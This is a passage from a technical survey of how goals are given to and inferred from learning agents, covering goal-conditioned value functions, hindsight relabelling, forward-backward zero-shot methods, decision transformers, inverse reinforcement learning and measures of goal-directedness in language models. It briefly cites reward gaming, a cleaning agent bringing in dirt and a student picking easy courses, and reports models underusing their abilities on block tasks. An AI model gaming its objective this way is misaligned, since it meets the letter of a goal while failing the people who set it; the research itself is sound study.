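$P_\pi$ is the distribution of experiences that the policy produces, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. If the mouse's goal is to complete the lever task on every trial, this distance is minus the natural logarithm of its success rate. It is 1.39 for a mouse that succeeds a quarter of the time, 0.69 for one that succeeds half the time and 0 for one that always succeeds. For goals like this, reducing the distance is the same as raising the probability that an LTL formula is true, so the new contribution is the way of describing states.

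That description can leave out information the mouse needs. When the mouse stands in the middle square, it has to go left if it hasn't touched the lever and right if it has, but a goal that only ranks success above failure treats both situations as equally unfinished. The paper notes that grouping past experience by telic state loses information and may not give the best policy. It predicts that agents using telic states would learn long sequences of this kind faster than agents trained on rewards alone, provided they represent their goal in enough detail, but it doesn't test this prediction on such a task.

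The approach also has to start from a given set of observations and actions, and it still needs a procedure to determine which experiences include coffee. Telic states help in choosing a vocabulary because they show which distinctions are worth making, but they don't help a system recognise a café in a camera image.

### Goals without crisp conditions

Davidson and colleagues give "I want to do well in school" as an example of a goal that is hard to translate into a program. People can recognise many ways of doing well without being able to write down a condition that covers them. Two people may also understand the words differently, so no single program is the correct translation. Language models can now turn ordinary text into PDDL, which saves labour but doesn't remove the ambiguity.

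Davidson and colleagues suggest representing a goal such as "doing well at school" by a probability distribution over programs. Suppose a student thinks there is a 60% chance that doing well means getting high grades and a 40% chance that it means understanding the material. If the student just maximises the expected score, a single program that weights grades by 0.6 and understanding by 0.4 can replace the two. The distribution becomes useful only if the student can find out more, for instance by asking a parent, and change the probabilities. Someone must also still write a program for "understanding the material", which is hardly easier than writing one for the original goal.

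The grade average alone would give a formal goal, but a student could achieve it by picking the easiest courses, much as Russell and Norvig's cleaning agent could succeed by bringing in dirt to clean up.

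## Goals as inputs to a learned policy

A designer who can't write a formula for "at the café" may still have the café's map coordinates or a photograph of it. Both can be written as lists of numbers, which a neural network can take as input. The instructed mouse's signal for cheese or water was the simplest possible input of this kind. The harder part is training the network to respond to these numbers with the right behaviour, including for goals that never came up in training.

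### One network for many goals

Colas and colleagues trace the idea of a single agent with many goals to 1993. Horde, a 2011 design, kept a separate value function for each goal and updated all of them from the same experience. The number of functions therefore grows with the number of goals, and none of the existing functions applies to a new goal.

*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced a collection of value functions with one network, $V(s, g)$, which estimates the expected return from state $s$ when the goal is $g$. The simplest version joins the state and the goal into one long input. A second version uses one small network to turn the state into a short vector $\phi(s)$ and another to turn the goal into a vector $\psi(g)$, and its estimate is their dot product, $\phi(s) \cdot \psi(g)$. For this version, the researchers put known values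 in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal, factored the table into short vectors, and trained the two networks to produce those vectors. This was about ten times faster than training on the values directly.

Short vectors can work because nearby goals usually require similar behaviour. Schaul and colleagues trained a network on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze, and it could then guide an agent to goals in the fourth. The network did generalise to new goals, but its training had already included the fourth room's squares as states, and the network shared features between states and goals. The researchers also supplied the correct values, so the network didn't have to learn them by trial and error.

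### Learning from a miss

An agent that learns by trial and error may rarely reach its goal, and then it gets almost no useful feedback. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) compares such an agent to a hockey player who shoots to the right of the net. The shot would have scored if the net had been further right. The paper's method therefore stores each episode both with the original goal and with a goal the agent did achieve, such as the state where it ended up.

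Suppose a mouse starts on square 2 of a long row and has three moves to reach square 6. Each move earns 0 if it ends on the goal and −1 otherwise. The mouse wanders and finishes on square 1.

| Move | Reward if the goal is square 6 | Reward if the goal is square 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 → 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 → 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 → 1 | −1 | 0 |

With the original goal, every move looks equally bad. Q-learning can learn from the relabelled copy that, when the goal is square 1, moving left from square 2 is worth 0 and moving right is worth at most −1. The next time the goal is square 1, the mouse can get there without repeating its detour. Relabelling makes sense because the goal affects which moves the mouse chooses but not where those moves lead.

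Andrychowicz and colleagues tested relabelling on a task in which an agent flips one bit at a time to turn a string of bits into a target string. A standard deep Q-learning agent solved the task for strings of up to 13 bits. With relabelling, it solved the task for strings of 50 bits, of which there are about $10^{15}$. The researchers also trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects, and its policies worked on a physical robot without further training. They found that training on many goals can be easier than training on one, so the method may help even when the designer cares about only one goal.

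Both ideas are now standard teaching material. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), for instance, presents universal value functions as a way to keep an industrial process at a chosen setpoint. But an agent trained only to reach target states can't follow a new request to avoid certain squares on the way, or to go to the nearer of two targets. Much current research therefore aims to build agents that accept any reward function.

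### From targets to any reward

In *zero-shot reinforcement learning*, an agent first learns from experience without rewards. When someone later specifies a reward function, the agent must produce a good policy almost immediately, with no further learning or planning. Researchers sometimes call these agents behavioural foundation models.

An early approach used *successor features*. The user picks some features of states, such as "at the cheese" and "in the water", and the agent learns how much of each feature its policies will accumulate. It can then evaluate those policies under any reward that is a weighted sum of the features, such as cheese minus twice the water. The user has to design the features in advance, which *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica et al., 2025) identifies as a drawback. Allowing every position in a continuous space as a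 target would take infinitely many features.

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, let the agent learn the features too. Their method starts from the *successor measure*, the discounted number of future visits to each state $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$:

$$M^{\pi}(s, a, s') = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_{t+1} = s' \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a,\ \pi)$$

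If the reward depends only on the state the agent reaches, the value of an action is the number of visits to each state times the reward there:

$$Q_r^{\pi}(s, a) = \sum_{s'} M^{\pi}(s, a, s')\, r(s')$$

This formula separates the environment and the policy, which determine $M$, from the goal, which determines $r$. Storing $M$ for every policy would take far too much space, so *forward-backward representations* approximate it with two learned vectors of $d$ numbers each:

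$$M^{\pi_z}(s, a, s') \approx F(s, a, z) \cdot B(s')\; \rho(s')$$

The forward vector $F$ summarises where the agent is heading, the backward vector $B$ summarises the ways of reaching $s'$, and $\rho(s')$ is the share of the training data in which $s'$ occurs. Putting this into the formula for $Q$ reduces the whole reward function to one goal vector, which the policy takes as input:

$$z = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\left[\, r(s)\, B(s) \,\right] \qquad\qquad \pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a\; F(s, a, z) \cdot z$$

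Touati and Ollivier prove that if the approximation is exact, this policy is optimal for every bounded reward function.

### Three rooms

*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) uses an environment small enough to work through by hand. A mouse starts in a hall, where it can stay or enter either a cheese room or a water room, and it can never leave a room it enters. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying in one place forever counts as $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$ visits. The training data contain each place equally often, so $\rho = 1/3$ for each.

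Three numbers are enough here. Let $B$ be $(1,0,0)$ for the hall, $(0,1,0)$ for the cheese room and $(0,0,1)$ for the water room. Then $F$ is three times the expected visits, and $z$ is a third of the rewards. If only cheese earns a reward of 1, the goal vector is $z = (0, \tfrac13, 0)$. Entering the cheese room gives $F = (0, 30, 0)$, so its value is $30 \times \tfrac13 = 10$. The same $F$ and $B$ handle other rewards:

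| Reward (hall, cheese, water) | Goal vector $z$ | Value of staying | Value of cheese room | Value of water room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | (0, ⅓, 0) | 9 | **10** | 0 |
| (0, 1, 2) | (0, ⅓, ⅔) | 18 | 10 | **20** |
| (2, 1, 0) | (⅔, ⅓, 0) | **20** | 10 | 0 |

The value of staying depends on what the mouse does next, which depends on its goal. With the first reward, the mouse would enter the cheese room one step late, so staying has a value of $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. With the third, it would stay forever. This is why $F$ takes $z$ as an input. It also makes training circular, because $F$ has to predict the results of policies that $F$ itself defines.

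Users can also combine goals by adding and subtracting their vectors. To reach a target while avoiding a forbidden place, Touati and Ollivier subtract a multiple of the forbidden place's $B$ from the target's. To reach the nearer of two targets, they add the two vectors. Their agents did both without training on these tasks. The agent combines the goals before it chooses its behaviour, as Abel and Ho's rat with the three cheeses should. But adding three cheese vectors wouldn't solve the rat's problem. The reward depends only on where the rat is, not on what it has eaten, so the rat would normally settle at one cheese and stay there. A designer would have to record in the state which cheeses the rat has eaten.

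### What the goal vector leaves out

The three-room example is exact because it has one number for each room. Zheng and colleagues prove that an exact representation needs at least one dimension for each combination of state and action, so the example would need nine numbers if rewards could also depend on the action. A robot with continuous joint angles would need infinitely many.

Suppose the mouse's vectors had only two numbers, with $(1, 0)$ for the hall and $(0, 1)$ for both the cheese room and the water room. A reward of 1 for cheese and −1 for water would then give

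$$z = \tfrac13 (0, 1) - \tfrac13 (0, 1) = (0, 0)$$

which is the same goal vector as for no reward at all. Rewards of 1,000 and −1,000 also give zero, so the agent predicts a value of 0 when the best achievable value is 10,000. Zheng and colleagues prove that with too few dimensions, there are always some reward functions for which such errors are arbitrarily large.

That is a worst case. Touati and Ollivier had acknowledged that compression loses information, but expected it to blur local details first. In one of their mazes, an agent using a 25-dimensional representation often stopped right next to its goal, but about 100 dimensions were enough to navigate the video game Ms. Pacman from screen images. Compression seems tolerable when the goal is to reach a rough location, and riskier when the goal depends on fine distinctions.

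More dimensions don't help if $B$ never receives the relevant information. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) describes a humanoid robot whose $B$ receives only the state of the robot's body. A reward for the position of a door isn't a function of that input, so the formula for $z$ doesn't apply. Logical goals had a similar difficulty, because a formula about levers is useless without a lever detector.

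The circular training also causes problems. When Zheng and colleagues trained the standard method in their three-state environment, it still had errors after 100,000 steps. Whether it converges in general is an open problem. They propose *one-step FB*, which learns only where the behaviour in the training data leads and uses this to choose the best next action. In the same environment, its errors became negligible within 40,000 steps.

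The price is short-sightedness. Suppose the training data came from a mouse that moved at random, and the reward is 2 in the hall and 1 in the cheese room. One-step FB assumes that a mouse that stays will go back to moving at random, which makes staying worth only about 7.1. It therefore sends the mouse to the cheese room for a value of 10, although staying for good is worth 20. On standard benchmarks it still does better than the original in most environments:

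| Environment | Original FB | One-step FB | Best of five other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (two-legged robot) | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Cheetah (running robot) | 271 | 378 | 187 |
| Quadruped (four-legged robot) | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Moving a single cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |

The highest possible score is 1,000 for the three simulated robots and 100 for the last two tasks. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) reported that forward-backward representations were consistently the best method, but these results no longer support that. Scores can be even lower when agents work from images. In *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the original method averaged 126 on the walker and 21 on the cheetah, and a version with better image features raised these to 396 and 237.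 All these agents accept any reward function over the states they observe, but they are often poor at collecting the reward.

Results also depend heavily on the training data. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) removed every leftward action from a maze dataset and tested whether policies could reach two targets. The standard method overestimated the value of the missing actions and reached neither target. A more conservative version, which lowers its value estimates for actions absent from the data, reached both by combining moves from the dataset. With smaller and poorer datasets, the standard method's predicted values rose although its actual returns were low, so an operator couldn't have relied on those predictions to detect poor performance.

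Armengol Urpí and colleagues address the problem while the agent is still gathering data. They train several copies of $F$ and have the agent try the goals for which value estimates differ most across the copies. This produced good policies from less data than other ways of exploring, but it can't be used when only an old dataset is available.

### Goals that are not sums of rewards

Even a perfect forward-backward representation covers only Markov rewards. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a goal that no such reward can express. There is one state with two actions, and the goal is to use both actions equally often. A reward function can make one action better or make them tie, but it can't make an even mixture better than both. The standard method may therefore never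 produce the mixture.

Their method allows any goal that is a differentiable function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. This includes the goal of the robot's owner who wanted different colours in two rooms, which no Markov reward can express. If $\mu(1, \text{red})$ is the discounted frequency with which the robot shows red in room 1, the owner could ask it to maximise

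$$\mu(1, \text{red})\,\mu(2, \text{blue}) + \mu(1, \text{blue})\,\mu(2, \text{red})$$

The two policies the owner accepts get a positive score, and the two the owner rejects get zero. The score still can't depend on the order of events unless the state records it, because visit frequencies are otherwise the same whether the mouse touched the lever before or after the cheese.

During training, *soft FB* adds a bonus for randomness, so the agent learns random policies as well as deterministic ones. The length of $z$ controls how random the policy is, from fully random at length 0 to almost deterministic near length 1. There is no general formula for turning a new goal into $z$, so Bagatella and colleagues draw 1,024 goal vectors, predict the visits each would produce and keep the one that scores best.

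In a simple environment where the agent makes one move on a plane, soft FB raised the score for exploring evenly from 0.37 to 0.90. On a task with a constraint, the standard method scored 0 and soft FB averaged 0.65, but soft FB's scores varied greatly across only three training runs. Both results depended on a separately trained model for predicting visits. Without it, soft FB scored 0.49 on the first task and 0 on the second. The two methods performed about equally on ordinary rewards, so the richer goal language reduced performance little, though it required more computation.

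### Asking for a result

The decision transformer, which predicts a winner's next move from recorded games, can also take a number as its goal. In Lili Chen and colleagues' 2021 version, engineers label every recorded step with the return still to come, and the network learns to predict the recorded action from that label and the recent history. A user then asks for a high return instead of a win.

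This can mistake luck for skill. Suppose the recordings contain 200 episodes with one choice each:

| Choice | Episodes | Results | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe payment | 100 | 5 every time | 5 |
| Gamble | 100 | 10 in ten episodes, 0 in ninety | 1 |

If a user asks for a return of 10, the only matching episodes are lucky gambles. A well-trained network will therefore gamble every time and average 1. If the user asks for 5, it takes the safe payment and gets 5, so asking for more produces less. An agent that compares average returns never makes this mistake. The reason lies in what the network learns to predict, which by Bayes' rule is

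$$P(a \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid a)\, P(a)}{P(R)}$$

where $a$ is the action and $R$ is the return. The safe payment never returns 10, so its probability is zero however bad the gamble is on average.

The term $P(a)$ adds a second distortion because it reflects the habits of whoever made the recordings. In a game where one opening wins 60% of the time and another wins 30%, players might choose the weaker one in 90 games out of 100. The weaker opening then produces 27 wins and the stronger one 6. When conditioned on a win, the network will choose the weaker opening about 82% of the time.

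The gambling problem disappears if every action has a fixed result, because a high return can't then come from luck. Otherwise, engineers can label each choice with the average return of similar choices, here 5 for the safe payment and 1 for the gamble. But estimating those averages means learning a value function, so the method loses some of its simplicity. Hindsight relabelling has a milder form of the same problem. If pulling a rope delivers cheese one time in ten and water otherwise, relabelling each pull with its result makes the rope look like a reliable way to get either. Keeping copies with the original goals only partly corrects this.

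### Which goals can a person read?

| Goal input | What it can express | How the system learns to use it | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target state | Reaching a place or arrangement | By trial and error, often with relabelled misses | Usually, as coordinates or a picture |
| Forward-backward vector | Any Markov reward in principle, but only roughly with few dimensions | By predicting future visits from data without rewards | Not directly |
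| Desired return | How much of one fixed reward to collect | By predicting recorded actions | Yes, but the number doesn't reveal what earns the reward |

A forward-backward vector is the most flexible of the three and the hardest to read, but engineers can partly decode it. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes how zero-shot methods link each goal vector to a reward that is linear in the state's features. With $B(s)$ as the features, an engineer can map $B(s) \cdot z$ for every place. In the three-room example, this recovers the original rewards, apart from a factor of three. If the vector had only two numbers, the map for "cheese good, water bad" would be blank, and the engineer would see that the goal had been lost before the mouse moved. But the map depends only on $B$ and $z$, while behaviour also depends on $F$. In a maze like Jeen's,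 where the data contain no leftward moves, the map could show the target in the right place while the agent went somewhere else.

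## Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

An engineer can infer a goal from a system's behaviour, even if the system has no goal vector or has one the engineer can't read. Ng and Russell introduced this problem as *inverse reinforcement learning*. It reverses the ordinary reinforcement learning problem of finding a good policy for a given reward function: the policy is given and assumed to be optimal, and the task is to find the reward function.

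### Many rewards for one behaviour

Different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. A reward of 1 for cheese perfectly explains the mouse that always found its cheese on the left and always walked left, but so does a reward of 100 for cheese, or a reward of 1 for reaching the left end. A reward of 0 for everything also works, because then no move is better than any other. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes all these kinds of ambiguity and credits Ng and Russell with noticing the problem. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions can fit equally well even with infinite data of the same kind.

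Some of the ambiguity is harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that someone who only wants a good policy needs a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one, so it doesn't matter whether cheese is worth 1 or 100. Confusing the cheese with the left end is also harmless while the cheese is there, but if the cheese is moved, the two goals require different policies.

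Inverse reinforcement learning finds a reward function for any policy. For example, a reward of 0 for everything explains a mouse that chooses its moves by flipping a coin. The method therefore can't establish whether a system has a goal. MacDermott and colleagues address that question by measuring how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a particular goal.

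### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In the simplest example, the mouse makes a single move, left or right, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. The causal model has three variables: the cheese's side $S$, the mouse's move $D$, and whether the mouse gets the cheese, $T$. The mouse can observe $S$, so $S$ influences $D$, and together they determine $T$. The hypothesis is that the mouse chooses $D$ to maximise a utility $U$, which is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

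To test this hypothesis, we need to know how a mouse with that goal would behave. A perfect mouse would always get the cheese, but a mouse can want cheese and still make mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average utility that a mouse could achieve. For each one, they take the most random policy that achieves it, which is the policy with the highest entropy. This assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its level of success. For a single decision, these policies have the form

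$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]\right)}{\sum_{d'} \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]\right)}$$

The number $\beta$ is the *rationality parameter*. At $\beta = 0$ the mouse moves at random, and as $\beta$ grows it heads for the cheese more and more reliably. The *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) of the mouse's actual policy $\pi$ is how much better the best of these policies predicts its moves than random guessing does:

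$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D} \left(\log \pi_\beta(D \mid S) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right)\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of available moves, and the sum covers every decision the system makes. In longer tasks, the formula for $\pi_\beta$ also accounts for later utility.

Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction uses $\beta = \ln 2$, because the probability of moving towards the cheese is then $2 / (2 + \tfrac12) = 0.8$. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$. Random guessing gives $\ln \tfrac12 = -0.69$, so the mouse scores $-0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$. This is just over a quarter of the maximum score, $0 + 0.69 = 0.69$, which a mouse gets if it always heads for the cheese and is therefore perfectly predictable.

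Doubling all utilities leaves the score unchanged, because halving $\beta$ gives the same policy. This is desirable because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. The score is zero if the mouse's moves can't affect the utility, because every policy then does equally well and the most random one chooses moves uniformly at random. The score can also rise with the number of decisions, since a longer task provides more evidence of a goal, so scores from tasks of different lengths are hard to compare.

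Because the parameter $\beta$ can be negative, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese is as predictable as one that always runs towards it, and both score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues reason that such consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success. They mention that one could put a minus sign on the score of any policy that does worse than chance, but they leave it out for simplicity. The signed score is better for checking whether a system pursues something dangerous, because it distinguishes pursuit from avoidance.

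### Choosing what to measure

When the utility function to test is unknown, as it often is, one can pick the variables that the system might care about, search over all utility functions of those variables and keep the highest score. The result depends heavily on the choice of variables. Suppose the instructed mouse receives the signals "cheese" and "water" equally often. If the only variable is which item it reaches, the mouse seems to choose cheese half the time regardless of where the cheese is, and its score is zero. If the variables also include the signal, one utility function rewards reaching the signalled item, and the score rises to 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues note more generally that an evaluator who ignores a goal-conditioned agent's instructions may conclude that it has no goal.

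The opposite mistake is also possible. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the variables include its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. For example, the habit mouse, which always goes left, scores zero for cheese but the maximum of 0.69 for reaching the left side. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would tell us little.

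The measure can't always distinguish means from ends. If a system's decisions affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate variables, its score for those variables is at least as high as its score for the outcome. A system working towards an outcome a week away will therefore also seem to have a goal for tomorrow. This helps evaluators, who don't have to wait a week for evidence, but a high score doesn't establish the system's ultimate goal.

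MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent has to get from one top corner to the other without stepping onto the cliff along the top row, while a wind sometimes pushes it towards the cliff. In one experiment, they increased the share of moves the agent chose at random. Its measured goal-directedness with respect to the environment's real reward fell from 2.4 with the least randomness to almost zero with the most.

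In the other experiment they made the task easier by enlarging the goal, and they measured a policy that was optimal for each size.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the real reward | Score for the best reward the search found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the real reward mostly fell as the goal grew, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. The other score stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal containing only those squares predicted its moves better than the goal it was optimal for. In the first row, the search should have found a reward that scored at least as high as the real one, but it uses gradient ascent and can get stuck, so its results are only lower bounds. These environments are tiny, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the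 calculation may be intractable in large ones. It also requires running other policies in the environment, so recordings of behaviour are not enough.

### Habits, rocks and sparse rewards

MEG compares a goal only with random behaviour, which is why the habit mouse can score so well. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare it with habit. They consider two explanations of a moving object in a grid with four coloured balloons. If it is a *device*, it reacts to what is in front of it and to its own last move, according to a fixed table with occasional errors. If it is an *agent*, it heads for one of the balloons, again with occasional errors. With equal prior probabilities, Bayes' rule gives

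$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{path}) = \frac{P(\text{path} \mid \text{agent})}{P(\text{path} \mid \text{agent}) + P(\text{path} \mid \text{device})}$$

The table gives the negative logarithm of each path's probability, so the explanation with the lower number is better.

| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
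| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight path, the difference of 6.85 makes an agent about 900 times more probable than a device. The method also classifies the clumsy trip to the blue balloon as an agent's, because the balloon is hard to reach by reacting to walls. The method allows only these two explanations, so it gives random movement a 92% probability of being a device's, even though neither explanation fits well.

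*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that this approach considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it isn't trying to, and it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. The paper defines an agent as something that would behave differently if its actions had different effects.

In their example, a mouse moves on ice to find cheese, which is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise, so heading right gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$. If the ice becomes so slippery that the probabilities of going the intended way and the other way are reversed, heading left is better. An experimenter makes this change, gives the mouse enough trials to notice,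 and checks whether it switches to heading left.

Under this test, a thermostat isn't an agent, because it doesn't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently if the heater cooled the room. Likewise, the training process of a reinforcement learning system is an agent, but the frozen policy it produces generally isn't. Butlin would count the frozen policy as an agent, so the two criteria differ on most policies trained by reinforcement learning.

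MacDermott and colleagues built on this work but criticise it for giving only a yes-or-no answer. The earlier method also requires someone to label in advance which variables describe the rules of the environment, and the same mouse can count as an agent or not depending on the labels. They concede that the method has one advantage, since changing the environment can expose a spurious goal, such as the left end of the row.

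Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted something cheaper to compute. They compare two ways of producing a policy, such as picking one at random and picking a reward function at random and then solving for a near-optimal policy. A policy's goal-directedness is the ratio of its probabilities under the two procedures:

$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{solved for a random reward})}{P(\pi \mid \text{picked at random})}$$

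A classifier can estimate this ratio. If both procedures were equally likely beforehand and the classifier gives a 90% probability that a policy came from the first, the ratio is $0.9 / 0.1 = 9$. In environments with ten states, the most useful feature was whether the policy stayed put. Policies that the classifier rated as goal-directed stayed put less and reached more states.

Xu and Rivera also use *sparse* rewards, which are close to zero almost everywhere and so should require planning further ahead. They imitated sparse rewards in the language model LLaMA-2-7B by fine-tuning some copies on a single random token in each text and others on every token. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations distinguished the two groups, even on a second set of mathematics problems. But learning from one token in each text is very different from planning for a distant reward, so the classifier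 may have detected how the models were trained rather than how strongly they pursue goals.

### Ability and effort in language models

A system may fail to reach a goal because it isn't pursuing it or because it isn't able to reach it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) names this as a problem for behavioural measures in general. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by first measuring what a model can do and then checking how much of that ability it uses. Their measure is

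$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full ability}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

where $R$ is the return on the task. A model that does as well as its abilities allow scores 1, even if it solves the task badly, and a model that acts at random scores 0.

The tasks involve blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In the *information gathering* task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. The researchers record the model's errors on a separate task, where it only has to estimate one block's height. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of this size and always stacks the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights.

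With four blocks, for example, a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair is 17 cm. If a model measures blocks well enough to reach 16.8 cm but its towers average 15.9 cm, its score is $0.9 / 1.8 = 0.5$.

| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the tallest two |
| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible |
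| Plan and execute | Also build the towers, while random changes to its actions and irrelevant text interfere |
| Combined | Do all of this without being given the heights |

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task for three, four and five blocks. Most did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfalls on the information gathering and combined tasks were too small to be certain of. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro's output included a note that it should probably measure each block several times, but the model continued after a single measurement and built a poor pair of towers.

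The score measures how well a model does relative to its abilities. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high because they did about as well as they could. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given arrangement but no better than the others at the whole task, so they scored lower. The models' order was roughly the same on all four tasks, which suggests the score reflects something general about each model.

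Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" slightly improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it did much worse than its measuring ability would have allowed.

The shortfall has other possible explanations. Long conversations can make language models less accurate, so the researchers also led the Gemini models through the separate steps in one long conversation. The models generally did better than on the whole task, so length was not the full explanation. Poor planning could also lower the score, but judging by the logs, the models nearly always had the right approach, though on three of the tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. A harder problem is that developers may have trained the models to be brief and to finish promptly. A model that stops measuring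 early might be pursuing that goal very consistently, but the score covers only the goal in the prompt.

These results cover only block-stacking tasks and models from early 2025. Everitt and colleagues excluded reasoning models because those models often made up the environment's replies. The best models already scored close to the maximum, so testing newer ones would require harder tasks. A related study, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), looked at preferences that were not supplied in the prompt. It tested a range of recent language models, though not the latest frontier ones, and found that the models' expressed preferences did not act as incentives for their behaviour.

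### Which goal, exactly?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Two of their cases support this less than they seem to. If a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, no policy is better at getting cheese than wandering about. If a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every move is optimal for reaching the black hole. In both cases MEG is zero for every policy. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest possible score in these cases, so every policy counts as equally goal-directed. But a score of zero seems right, because behaviour that can't affect an outcome provides no evidence about whether the mouse wants it.

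Their objection about precision is more serious. A mouse that runs to cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow or an end to its hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now or only to claim it. One can always add another condition to a goal, and behaviour that fits the original goal will often fit the longer one too. In CliffWorld, for example, the agent's moves fitted a goal of fewer squares better than the one it was optimal for. An experimenter can separate any two of these goals, for instance by feeding the mouse first to see whether it still runs to the cheese, but there will always be other possible goals.

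Goal-directedness is also harder to measure when agents interact. If two mice compete for one piece of cheese, a mouse that moves away from it may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, an observer has to model what each mouse believes about the other, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. MEG treats everything outside the system as part of the environment, so it is poorly suited to agents that respond to one another.

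Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such scores describe the relation between a system and the framework someone uses to model it. That is true, but the scores aren't arbitrary, because two researchers who agree on the environment, the variables and the candidate goals will calculate the same known-utility MEG. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

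### What behaviour can't reveal

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that an observer who knows a system's goal exactly, and has watched it for as long as necessary, may still be unable to predict its choices in a new situation, because they also depend on its world model.

In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, and the system knows exactly how often each treatment works. It is about to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at a level that only two of the five types have naturally. The system has never seen the other three types at that level. Here are two world models that agree on everything in the training data:

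| | Recover with A | Recover with B |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, under either world model | 2 in 5 | 3 in 5 |
| With the second drug, under the first world model | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
| With the second drug, under the second world model | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 |

A system with the first model would choose B for the new patients, and one with the second would choose A. Both have the goal of patient recovery and have behaved identically until now, so no amount of the old data would let an observer determine which one is treating the patients.

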